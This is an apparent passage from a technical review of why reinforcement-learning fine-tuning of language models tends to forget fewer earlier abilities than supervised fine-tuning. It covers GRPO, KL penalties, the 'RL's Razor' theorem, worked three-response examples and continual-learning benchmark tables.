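| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.2 | 11.1 | 25.5 | 27.8 | 38.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 7.7 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 14.6 | 60.4 | 3.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 24.2 | 9.4 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 | 6.4 | 11.9 | 2.9 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
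| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 8.4 | 29.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

On the Llama model, SFT lowered scores on the other tasks by 27.8 to 38.5 points, while GRPO lowered them by at most 3.4. GRPO also gained more than SFT on MMLU and far more on Countdown, so its smaller losses didn't come from learning less. SFT learned more only in instruction following. The gap was even starker in chat quality. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero and Qwen's from 36.5% to 0.4%. After GRPO on the same task, Llama's win rate was 42.0% and Qwen's was 34.6%.

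These GRPO runs included a reference penalty, with β at 0.05, so the table alone can't show what happens without one. Chen and colleagues repeated the runs at β = 0 and found a similar balance of gain and drop in every case except Llama models trained on IFEval, which had shown the most forgetting of the GRPO runs in the table even with the penalty. So the penalty wasn't what preserved the old abilities in most of these runs, but it did contribute for Llama models on IFEval. Clipping can't be the explanation either, because the team made only one update per batch.

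Two of the tests for forgetting, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, measure safety. Chen and colleagues included them because fine-tuning often weakens safety behaviour, but they report the scores only as part of an average over five test sets. An average drop of 3.4 points could come from a loss of 17 points on one set and none on the others. The small average drops are encouraging, but they don't establish that the models still refuse harmful requests.

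### Is it the data or the algorithm?

RL differs from SFT in more than the source of its data. It also learns from failures, because GRPO makes wrong answers less likely, whereas SFT has only answers to imitate. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences by training with four objectives on the chemistry task:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
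| Fixed responses from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, which amounts to sampling from the current model and doing SFT on the successes. SimPO trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, without a reference model. The two on-policy methods (top row) retained more of the old abilities and reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. SimPO caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. On this task, using on-policy data therefore made a large difference, while learning from failures made little.

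But the bottom row differs from the top in two ways. Its responses are fixed, and other models wrote them. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues used a method they call Self-SFT, in which the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt and was then trained to imitate the correct ones. The model forgot severely even though it had written every answer itself. A smaller learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then fell short on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

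In iterative SFT, the model writes a new set of answers at the start of each pass and is then trained on the correct ones. Two Qwen models trained this way on IFEval and MMLU matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also came close to GRPO, with slightly less gain and slightly more forgetting. Data can therefore be somewhat out of date and still help, which is useful because generating new responses at every step takes a lot of compute.

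A third team explains differently why RL does better than SFT. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images and text, on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence. They compared SFT with GRPO and two other RL algorithms, RLOO and ReMax, which differ from GRPO mainly in how they calculate advantages. They tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. For both tests, the prompts asked the model to reason before answering.

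| Method | Average on the seven tasks | Points lost from each task's best | MMLU-Pro | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.5 | – | 47.5 | 86.6 |
| SFT | 54.0 | 10.4 | 30.6 | 81.4 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 60.0 | 2.3 | 48.3 | 88.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 59.5 | – | 45.2 | 74.2 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | 2.1 | 45.1 | 88.2 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | 3.8 | 35.4 | 85.2 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly stabilises training and is not the primary cause of retention. The seven-task average supports this, but there is still a reason to keep the penalty. Without it, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and the team had to restart several times from earlier checkpoints. The POPE score also fell by 12.4 points, although it rose by 5.4 when the prompt asked for a direct answer. The model trained with ReMax lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro even though it learned from its own outputs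 and had the penalty, so on-policy training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its general knowledge. Each of these results comes from a single run.

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues attribute RL's retention to selective updates. GRPO makes no update when every sampled answer to a prompt earns the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model toward the given answer even when it has already mastered the prompt or cannot solve it. They support this with a training run on problems that the starting model never solved in its sampled attempts, in which accuracy first rose and then declined. They call the explanation empirically motivated and not formally proven.

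Other results fit the explanation poorly. It implies that 1–0 REINFORCE should retain little, because it updates on every correct answer even when the model has mastered the prompt, but it retained about as much as GRPO. Chen and colleagues point to their own REINFORCE runs, which mostly forgot as little as GRPO without using its advantage calculation. These runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because on Countdown REINFORCE gained only 7.5 points on Llama, so less forgetting would be expected, and on IFEval it forgot twice as much as GRPO for a similar gain. Lai and colleagues' account also doesn't easily explain the results of a filter they built to remove unsolved problems. The filter used about half the data and cut training time by 44%, but the model lost 4.5 points on earlier tasks, compared with 2.3 when trained on all the data. In a smaller test, though, training on the filtered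 data caused less forgetting than training on a random sample of equal size.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues claim that RL keeps a model close to its starting point even without a KL penalty, and they offer a theorem to explain why. Their RL runs had no penalty. Lai and colleagues respond that removing the penalty didn't cause severe forgetting in their own runs, which is compatible with *RL's Razor*.

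### The nearest correct policy

The theorem begins with rejection sampling. Suppose a model with distribution $p$ writes many responses to one prompt, and we throw away the wrong ones. The responses that remain follow $p(\cdot\mid S)$, where $S$ is the set of correct responses, and they keep the relative probabilities they had under $p$. Among all distributions $q$ that are always correct, this is the closest to $p$ in KL divergence. To see why, write the divergence as

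$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S)$$

The second term is the same for every such $q$. The first is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$. Mathematicians call this step a projection because it finds the nearest point in a set, as dropping a perpendicular finds the nearest point on a line.

In the three-response example from the first section, the starting model gives the wrong answer A a probability of 0.5 and the correct answers B and C probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Three policies earn full reward but diverge from the starting model by different amounts. Rejection sampling discards A and raises B to 0.6 and C to 0.4, which gives a divergence of $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69 nats. Always answering B gives a divergence of 1.20 nats, and always answering C gives 1.61.

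Policy gradient, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE and GRPO, updates the model to make rewarded samples more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues describe this as a repeated pair of steps. The first finds the always-correct distribution nearest to the current policy, which is what rejection sampling does. The second fits the model to that distribution. If the model class has a suitable geometry and contains an always-correct policy, repeating the two steps leads to

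$$\pi^{\dagger}=\arg\min_{\pi\,\in\,P^*\cap\,\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\Pi$ is the set of policies the model can represent and $P^*$ is the set of policies that are always correct. This is a reverse KL divergence, the same kind that the reference penalty uses. In the example, the theorem gives the 0.6/0.4 split, to which the penalised optimum also tends as β approaches zero. RL without a penalty would then resolve ties between correct answers just as a very small penalty does.

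The proof assumes that the second step fits the model exactly each time, or that the errors over the whole run add up to a finite total. It also assumes that the policies form an exponential family. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form one, and that this may prevent exact convergence to the nearest policy.

Self-SFT is a difficult case for this idea. Its training answers are rejection samples from the starting model, so a perfect fit to unlimited data would give exactly the nearest correct policy, but Chen and colleagues saw severe forgetting. This is probably because the model trained on at most five answers per prompt, in two passes, and so learned those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. *RL's Razor* includes a test that avoids this problem, a small image-classification task with only ten possible labels. In that test,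 SFT on labels drawn from the nearest correct distribution caused even less forgetting than RL.

### Checking the theorem on three responses

The theorem's assumptions matter even in the three-response example. The calculation in this subsection is not in *RL's Razor*. It treats the model as a softmax over three separate scores $\theta_A$, $\theta_B$ and $\theta_C$, so that each probability is proportional to $e^{\theta}$. It also uses the exact average gradient, with no sampling noise. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give that gradient as

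$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big)$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, 0.5 at the start. The gradient is −0.25 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.10 for C. B's score rises one and a half times as fast as C's, although both answers are correct, because B was likelier to begin with. The ratio between them therefore moves away from 3 to 2 at the first update, and the wider the gap becomes, the larger B's advantage in later updates.

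With very small steps, the formula makes $e^{-\theta_y}$ fall at the rate $(1-J)/Z$ for each correct answer, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\theta}$ over all three responses. This rate is the same for B and C, so the gap between $e^{-\theta_C}$ and $e^{-\theta_B}$ stays constant. If we start each score at the logarithm of its probability, the gap is $1/0.2-1/0.3$, or 1.67. As A's probability approaches zero, $e^{-\theta_B}$ falls to zero, but $e^{-\theta_C}$ can't fall below 1.67. B's score therefore grows without limit while C's stays bounded, and the policy tends toward always answering B.

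| A (wrong) | B | C | Reverse KL from start (nats) | Smallest KL at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.69 |

At 95% accuracy the policy is only 0.04 nats further from the start than it needs to be, so the theorem is a good approximation up to that point. The excess builds up late, when accuracy has almost stopped rising, and reaches 0.51 nats in the limit. This is consistent with the proof, because its condition on errors fails here. Late in the run, A's probability falls roughly as one over the number of updates. The fitting error at each update is at least that large, so the sum of the errors grows without limit.

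Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each score affects the probabilities, does preserve the ratio. In this setting, as Mei and colleagues show, it simply adds the step size times the reward to each score. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs (2025)* gives the general form, in which the policy after any number of updates is the starting policy multiplied by the exponential of accumulated values. With a step size η, that means

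$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\eta\,r(x,y)}$$

after $k$ updates. B and C have equal rewards, so they stay at 3 to 2 and end at 0.6 and 0.4. The policy also passes through every optimum of the penalised objective on the way, with β equal to $1/(k\eta)$. Here the theorem's answer is exactly right.

But that result needs exact gradients. Mei and colleagues prove that when natural policy gradient estimates the reward from responses it samples itself, it can settle on any single response, including a bad one. When a response is sampled, its probability rises sharply, so it is more likely to be sampled again. Language-model training does not closely match either idealised case because it uses sampled gradients, an optimizer such as AdamW, and weights that all responses share.

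GRPO appears to drift in the same direction as the plain gradient. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show that without a KL penalty, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct responses is proportional to the difference in their probabilities. They confirmed this on a small softmax model with three correct outputs, where the output with the highest initial probability took over. When the three started with equal probabilities, chance differences in sampling determined which one took over. Training also has almost no opportunity to restore a response once it is rare, because it rarely appears in the samples. A response with a probability of 0.001 appears in a group of eight less than 1% of the time.

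The effect matters beyond toy models. Lochab and colleagues added a term that spreads probability evenly over the correct answers and trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics. With 64 attempts per problem, the models solved up to 10 percentage points more of AIME 2024 than they did when trained with ordinary GRPO, and their first-attempt accuracy was similar. An even spread can itself move a model away from its starting point, since the starting model may have had good reason to favour one correct answer. But the result shows that ordinary GRPO narrows the range of solutions a model can find, and measuring only first-attempt accuracy would not detect this kind of drift.

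### Old and new behaviour in a two-part policy

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a simulation. They use "forward" and "reverse" for the divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and an ideal target policy $\pi^*$, not between the trained policy and its starting point. SFT minimises forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, because it raises the probability of responses drawn from $\pi^*$. Penalised RL minimises reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, by the identity in the first section.

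In the simulation, whether RL forgets more depends on the shape of the starting policy. The usual intuition is that it should forget more, because reverse KL can concentrate on one part of the target and neglect the rest, while forward KL spreads probability to cover everything the target produces. The simulation's target is a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The intuition holds when the trained policy is a single bell curve that starts over the old part. By the time the policy covers 90% more of the new part, its overlap with the old part has fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL.

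The result changes when the trained policy also has two parts, one near the old knowledge and one some distance from the new task. Reverse KL moves the second part to the new task and leaves the first mostly unchanged. Forward KL stretches the second part and takes probability from the first, which reduces the overlap with old knowledge by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the two-part policy because it has many kinds of behaviour.

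The simulation's evidence for RL is somewhat less clear than this suggests. The run in which forward KL forgot used a learning rate 15 times that of the reverse KL run. At the same low rate, forward KL didn't forget, but it also failed to learn the new task. When the team placed the new task further away, reverse KL began to forget as well. The account also doesn't cover training without a reference policy (β = 0), because the identity that rewrites RL as minimising a reverse divergence holds only when β is above zero. It therefore can't explain why most of the team's language models retained their abilities at β = 0 too.

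Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a mixture of this kind mathematically. They distinguish between the old part losing all its probability and the old part keeping its probability but shifting. They also find that under forward KL, mixing in old data protects old behaviour by changing the optimum. Under reverse KL, old data leave the optimum unchanged but ensure that small batches don't miss the old part entirely.

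### When correct answers from elsewhere cause forgetting

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how imitating demonstrations can damage a simple linear model even when every demonstration is correct. A question such as 2 + 2 has several equally good answers, including "4", "four" and "The answer is 4", and a teacher may prefer one. During SFT, the model learns this preference along with the answer. Because the same weights determine both wording and meaning, learning to favour one wording can also raise that wording's score on old questions where it expresses the wrong answer.

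Liang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a model trained with SFT must then make errors on an old task it had mastered, while one trained with RL makes none. The conditions include a teacher that favors particular wordings more strongly for one answer than for the other, and a starting model that favors no wording. The second condition is unrealistic for a language model. It corresponds to starting B and C at equal probability in the three-response example, which is the only case where the plain gradient keeps them equal.

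*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (2026)* traces the damage to tokens to which the model gives a low probability while being confident of a different one. SFT data contain many of these tokens, but they are rare in text the model has written itself. When the researchers excluded them from SFT, forgetting almost disappeared on their benchmarks. This fits the idea that unfamiliar text causes the harm, and it suggests that developers can avoid much of the harm without switching to RL.

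How much a model forgets during SFT also depends on the teacher. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning (2026)*, two models were trained to imitate solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher. The Qwen model even beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions outside its training task. An SFT baseline with a poorly matched teacher can therefore make RL look better at preventing forgetting than it is.

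### On-policy sampling without RL

The strongest evidence against crediting on-policy data with keeping a model near its starting point comes from an experiment that changed only the source of the training responses. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either model can generate the responses on which the two are compared. In the main experiments, they trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, with three random seeds per setting.

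The learning rate affected forgetting much more than whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses, which made little difference. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5\times10^{-5}$, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer sweep of rates on the arithmetic task, students that learned from the teacher's responses forgot slightly less than those that learned from their own in nearly every comparison. The lower rate didn't have to reduce accuracy on the new tasks, which stayed between 71% and 73% at both rates with forward KL from teacher to student. Learning from their own responses did help students solve harder versions of the arithmetic task.

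This doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, because distillation has a different goal from RL. A correctness reward treats all correct answers equally, so training can leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every token, whichever model generated the text. *Denser ≠ Better (2026)* proves a related point about on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is the model itself with extra information in its prompt. Although the student generates the responses, matching the teacher on them can still move the student further from its starting point than its success rate requires. The argument for the theorem in *RL's Razor* therefore depends on both on-policy data and a reward that leaves the choice among correct answers open.

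*Surgical Post-Training (2026)* also finds that training on data close to the model's own outputs is not enough to prevent drift. SFT on lightly corrected versions of the model's outputs steadily reduced its IFEval score, while a reward-based loss on similar data did not. But that loss defines its reward relative to a frozen reference model, so the difference may be due more to the reference model than to the use of rewards.

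The findings of Piskorz and colleagues also affect how much we can trust the earlier comparisons. Lai and colleagues trained with SFT at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and with RL at $10^{-6}$, so some of the forgetting they attribute to SFT may come from the higher rate. The comparison in *RL's Razor* is more convincing on this point because it covered overlapping ranges of learning rates and judged each method by its best results.

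## Does distance from the starting model predict what it forgets?

Staying near the starting model protects old abilities only if distance and forgetting rise together. Shenfeld and colleagues found that they did in their experiments, and proposed a law. When a model trains on a new task, the amount it forgets depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

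where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained model and $\tau$ is the set of prompts for the new task. The divergence here is forward KL.

Surprisingly, $\tau$ contains no old tasks. Earlier researchers had linked forgetting to changes in a model's outputs on its old tasks, but a language model has too many of those to list. Developers always have the new prompts, so if the law held in general, they could watch one number during training and know how much the model was forgetting without testing any old ability.

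### The ParityMNIST experiment

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so the team built a small image task, ParityMNIST, from a standard set of handwritten digits. The network sees a digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different policies are therefore equally right, as with language tasks.

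The network had three layers and ten outputs. The team first trained it on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing from another standard set, FashionMNIST, with an extra input to indicate the task. They then trained it on parity alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. They compared five methods:

- GRPO
- GRPO with a KL penalty, at a coefficient of 0.1
- SFT with every even digit labelled 0 and every odd digit labelled 1
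- SFT with even digits labelled 0 or 4 at random and odd digits labelled 1 or 5
- SFT with "oracle" labels, chosen to keep the network as close as possible to its starting point

With 15 learning rates and checkpoints saved during training, each method produced about 500 results. For each measure of change, the team fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

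| Measure of change from the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
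| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

Reverse KL, which the reference penalty uses, predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL. The Fisher-weighted measure, which gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect the network's outputs, did much worse. It had an apparent advantage because the team calculated its weightings on inputs from the old task, while the KL measures used only inputs from the new task.

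A wide sweep of settings makes a high R² easier to reach, because anything that grows during training tends to rise with forgetting. But weight change also grows during training, and it predicted forgetting far less well than KL did. Results for the two arbitrary labellings also fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL, even though the same gain in accuracy on the new task came with different losses on the old one.

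The team also tested the idea that RL forgets less because it changes only a few weights. The RL updates looked sparse only because the training used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away very small updates. When the team repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same.

The law may hold unusually well for the small network because its two tasks share the same ten outputs. Training it to answer 0 for every even digit can easily raise the probability of the first clothing category as well, so the change in its outputs on the new task is a good guide to the change on the old one. A language model's mathematics answers and its refusals may have less in common.

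### The oracle test

A correlation can't show that distance causes forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They calculated the labels that would make the network perfectly accurate on parity while moving it as little as possible, and trained on those labels with ordinary SFT. As described in the previous section, this SFT run forgot less than RL. It also gave the best trade-off in the experiment. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched that network's accuracy and retention. Both results suggest that the final policy matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

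The oracle test was fairly easy, however. In the first round of training, each digit's label was a random digit of the right parity, so the starting network had learned to spread its answers over the five correct digits. The oracle labels kept roughly that spread, which made oracle SFT close to continuing the original training. We would therefore expect it to do little damage.

The oracle's definition also has a mathematical problem. The appendix defines it as the distribution with the smallest forward KL among those that are always correct. But forward KL is infinite whenever the trained model gives zero probability to an answer that the starting model sometimes gave, including a wrong one. A formula in *Denser ≠ Better* helps here. If the starting model $p$ is correct with probability $z$ and the trained model $q$ with probability $\alpha$, then

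$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=z\log\frac{z}{\alpha}+(1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha}+z\,\mathrm{KL}(p^+\|\,q^+)+(1-z)\,\mathrm{KL}(p^-\|\,q^-)$$

where $p^+$ and $q^+$ are the two models' distributions over correct answers only, and $p^-$ and $q^-$ are their distributions over wrong answers. The first two terms depend only on accuracy before and after training, so every method that reaches the same accuracy pays them. The last two are avoidable. They are zero when the model keeps its original proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones, so labels that keep the original proportions among correct answers are still the right choice for the oracle.

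The three-response example from the first section shows the size of each part. The starting model is right half the time, so reaching 95% accuracy adds 0.83 nats of forward KL, however the model splits probability between the two correct answers. Keeping their probabilities at a ratio of 3 to 2 adds nothing more, while giving B 0.94 and C 0.01 adds another 0.58 nats. Forward KL therefore also rises when a model gets better at the new task, so a comparison between two methods is fair only when they reach similar accuracy.

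### Weaker evidence from language models

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments on language models, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the shortfall from 0.96 to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the fit's errors average zero. But that is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it can't distinguish noise from a missing cause. They also acknowledge that they can't yet explain how a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, and that the law is untested on the largest models.

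Chen and colleagues tested the law on their own runs, estimating forward KL from 100 examples of each training task. Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. They published the individual values for the two smallest models. Each cell below gives the KL, followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

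| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

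GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL had the smaller drop in four of the six rows. Some of those differences are small enough to be noise, but the gap on Qwen's Countdown run is 10 points.

KL values from different tasks are even harder to compare. Llama moved 70.6 nats when trained on Countdown with GRPO and lost nothing on average, while Qwen moved only 3.0 nats in Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. One likely reason is that KL is summed over a response's tokens, so tasks with longer answers give larger values. Pooling the tasks may therefore make the law look worse than it is within any one of them. The differences between tasks also mean that developers can't set one safe KL limit for all of them.

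Nie (2026) found runs in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that had drifted equally far from the starting model but forgotten very different amounts. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small Alibaba model, on grade-school math using low-rank adapters. Nie measured retention as the model's score after training divided by its score before, averaged over MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

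| Training | Drift | Retention | Mathematics (44.8% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | 0.00956 | 1.00 | 51.2% |
| Deliberately harsh SFT | 0.01093 | 0.83 | 42.0% |
| On-policy distillation from the harsh SFT model | 0.01092 | 0.95 | 46.6% |
| On-policy distillation from the mild SFT model | 0.01470 | 0.98 | 51.2% |
| On-policy RL | 0.01098 | 0.99 | 47.2% |

Harsh SFT and distillation from the resulting model ended with almost identical drift, but one lost 17% of its old scores and the other 5%. The run that drifted furthest lost only 2%. Nie concludes that it also matters whether training corrects text the model writes itself or text from a dataset.

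Nie measured drift with maximum mean discrepancy rather than KL, so the study doesn't directly test Shenfeld and colleagues' law. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the average features of two sets of samples. Here the features came from the words in the model's outputs, so the measure can miss a change in meaning if the vocabulary stays similar. Nie also presents the study as small-scale evidence for a hypothesis. It does show that a single measure of how far a model's text has moved can miss large differences in what the model has lost.

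### Forgetting over a sequence of tasks

The comparisons so far mostly involve one new task, but developers often train a model on several in turn. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier work made RL look less prone to forgetting than it is. They point out that Lai and colleagues tested retention on datasets two to seven years older than the model. The model may have seen similar material in pretraining, which would make those tasks easier to retain.

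They assembled five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medical images, routes through a grid, mathematics, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that takes images and text, on the tasks in that order. The table compares average accuracy measured just after each task with average accuracy on all five at the end.

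| Model and method | Just after each task | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SFT | 57.5 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| 2B, GRPO without KL | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2B, GRPO with KL (β = 0.04) | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| 2B, GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 14.8 |
| 4B, SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| 4B, GRPO without KL | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B, GRPO with KL (β = 0.04) | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| 4B, GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
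| 8B, SFT | 62.6 | 42.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B, GRPO without KL | 66.1 | 56.6 | 9.5 |
| 8B, GSPO | 69.4 | 55.6 | 13.8 |

Models trained with RL forgot a good deal at every size. The averages understate the losses because they include the last task, which the model had no time to forget. With GRPO and no KL term, the 4-billion-parameter model lost an average of 13.6 points on the four earlier tasks. But RL caused much less forgetting than SFT. The same model scored about 34% on average before training. It kept 14 of the 25 points it gained from GRPO without KL, but fewer than 6 of the 28 it gained from SFT.

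The comparison with SFT is imperfect because the SFT models learned from bare answers and answered directly, while the RL models reasoned first. Luo's team also used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for RL, five times that of Lai's team, so the newer datasets may not be the only reason Luo's team saw more forgetting.

The runs also damaged abilities the model had before training on any of the five tasks. On eleven general tests of images and text, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 59.5 to 53.1 after GRPO without KL, to 50.9 after GSPO and to 44.9 after SFT. After GRPO, its score on RealworldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, fell from 68.2 to 47.6, but its score on MathVista rose from 56.9 to 65.1. None of the eleven tests measures refusals of harmful requests.

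Other studies from 2026 also found that RL can forget, by amounts that varied widely with the task:

- In *Taming the Implicit* (2026), GRPO and RLOO held up for most of a sequence of multimodal tasks and then forgot markedly in the later stages, most visibly after a stage on mathematics and logic.
- *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports about 20 points of forgetting with GRPO over ten image-classification tasks, but only about 7 over five object-detection tasks. Without written reasoning, forgetting in object detection nearly doubled.
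- *CapTrack* (2026) measured an average decline of about 4% across groups of abilities after a single round of GRPO on legal text, using a learned reward model.

### Did the KL penalty help?

Luo and colleagues report that adding a KL penalty consistently reduced how much the model learned and didn't consistently improve its final accuracy. Their tables support this. The penalised run finished 3.7 points ahead at 4 billion parameters and 2.0 points behind at 2 billion, and they report no such run at 8 billion.

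The same tables contradict the stronger claim in their introduction, that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting. With the penalty, forgetting fell from 10.9 to 6.5 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 11.6 to 6.5 in the smaller one. The smaller model forgot less partly because it learned less. The 4-billion-parameter model learned almost as much with the penalty as without it, so there the penalty does seem to have protected what the model had already learned.

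Most of the difference in final accuracy comes from one task, finding a route through a grid. At 4 billion parameters, the penalised run scored 32.7% on this task and the unpenalised run 15.3%, which accounts for 3.5 points of the 3.7-point overall difference. At 2 billion, the unpenalised run did better on the task, scoring 17.1% against 4.4%. On average across the other four tasks, the penalised run finished slightly ahead at both sizes, by 0.3 points at 4 billion and 0.7 at 2 billion.

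Scores on grid routes may swing so much because the model gets credit only if every move is right. A model that gets each move right 95% of the time completes a ten-move route 60% of the time, but at 90% per move it completes only 35%. The paper gives one result for each setting, so chance could explain why the penalty helped on this task at one size and hurt at the other. The evidence is too thin to either recommend the penalty or call it useless.

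Luo and colleagues also misdescribe *RL's Razor* when they say it credits RL's retention partly to the KL term in the training objective. The paper's language-model and robot runs had no KL term, and only one of its five ParityMNIST methods had one. The law is about measured divergence, whether or not the training objective penalises it.

### A guarantee that uses the old prompts

Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty measures KL on the wrong prompts. They prove that KL on an old task's prompts limits how much reward the model can lose on that task.

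For one old prompt, let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions over responses before and after the later training. If rewards on the task span a range of at most $B$, the expected reward can change by at most $B$ times the total variation between $P$ and $Q$. The worst case is when all the probability that moves goes from the best response to the worst. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$.

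To cover the whole task, we average over its prompts. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so the bound still holds with the average KL inside the root. Finally, the KL of a response is the sum of the divergences at each token. For responses of $H$ tokens, it equals $H$ times the mean per-token divergence $\bar K$, measured along text that the earlier model wrote. Together these steps give

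$$|\eta(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})-\eta(\pi)|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar K}$$

where $\eta$ is the expected reward on the old task, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model just after it learned that task, and $\bar K$ uses forward KL, from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ to the current model.

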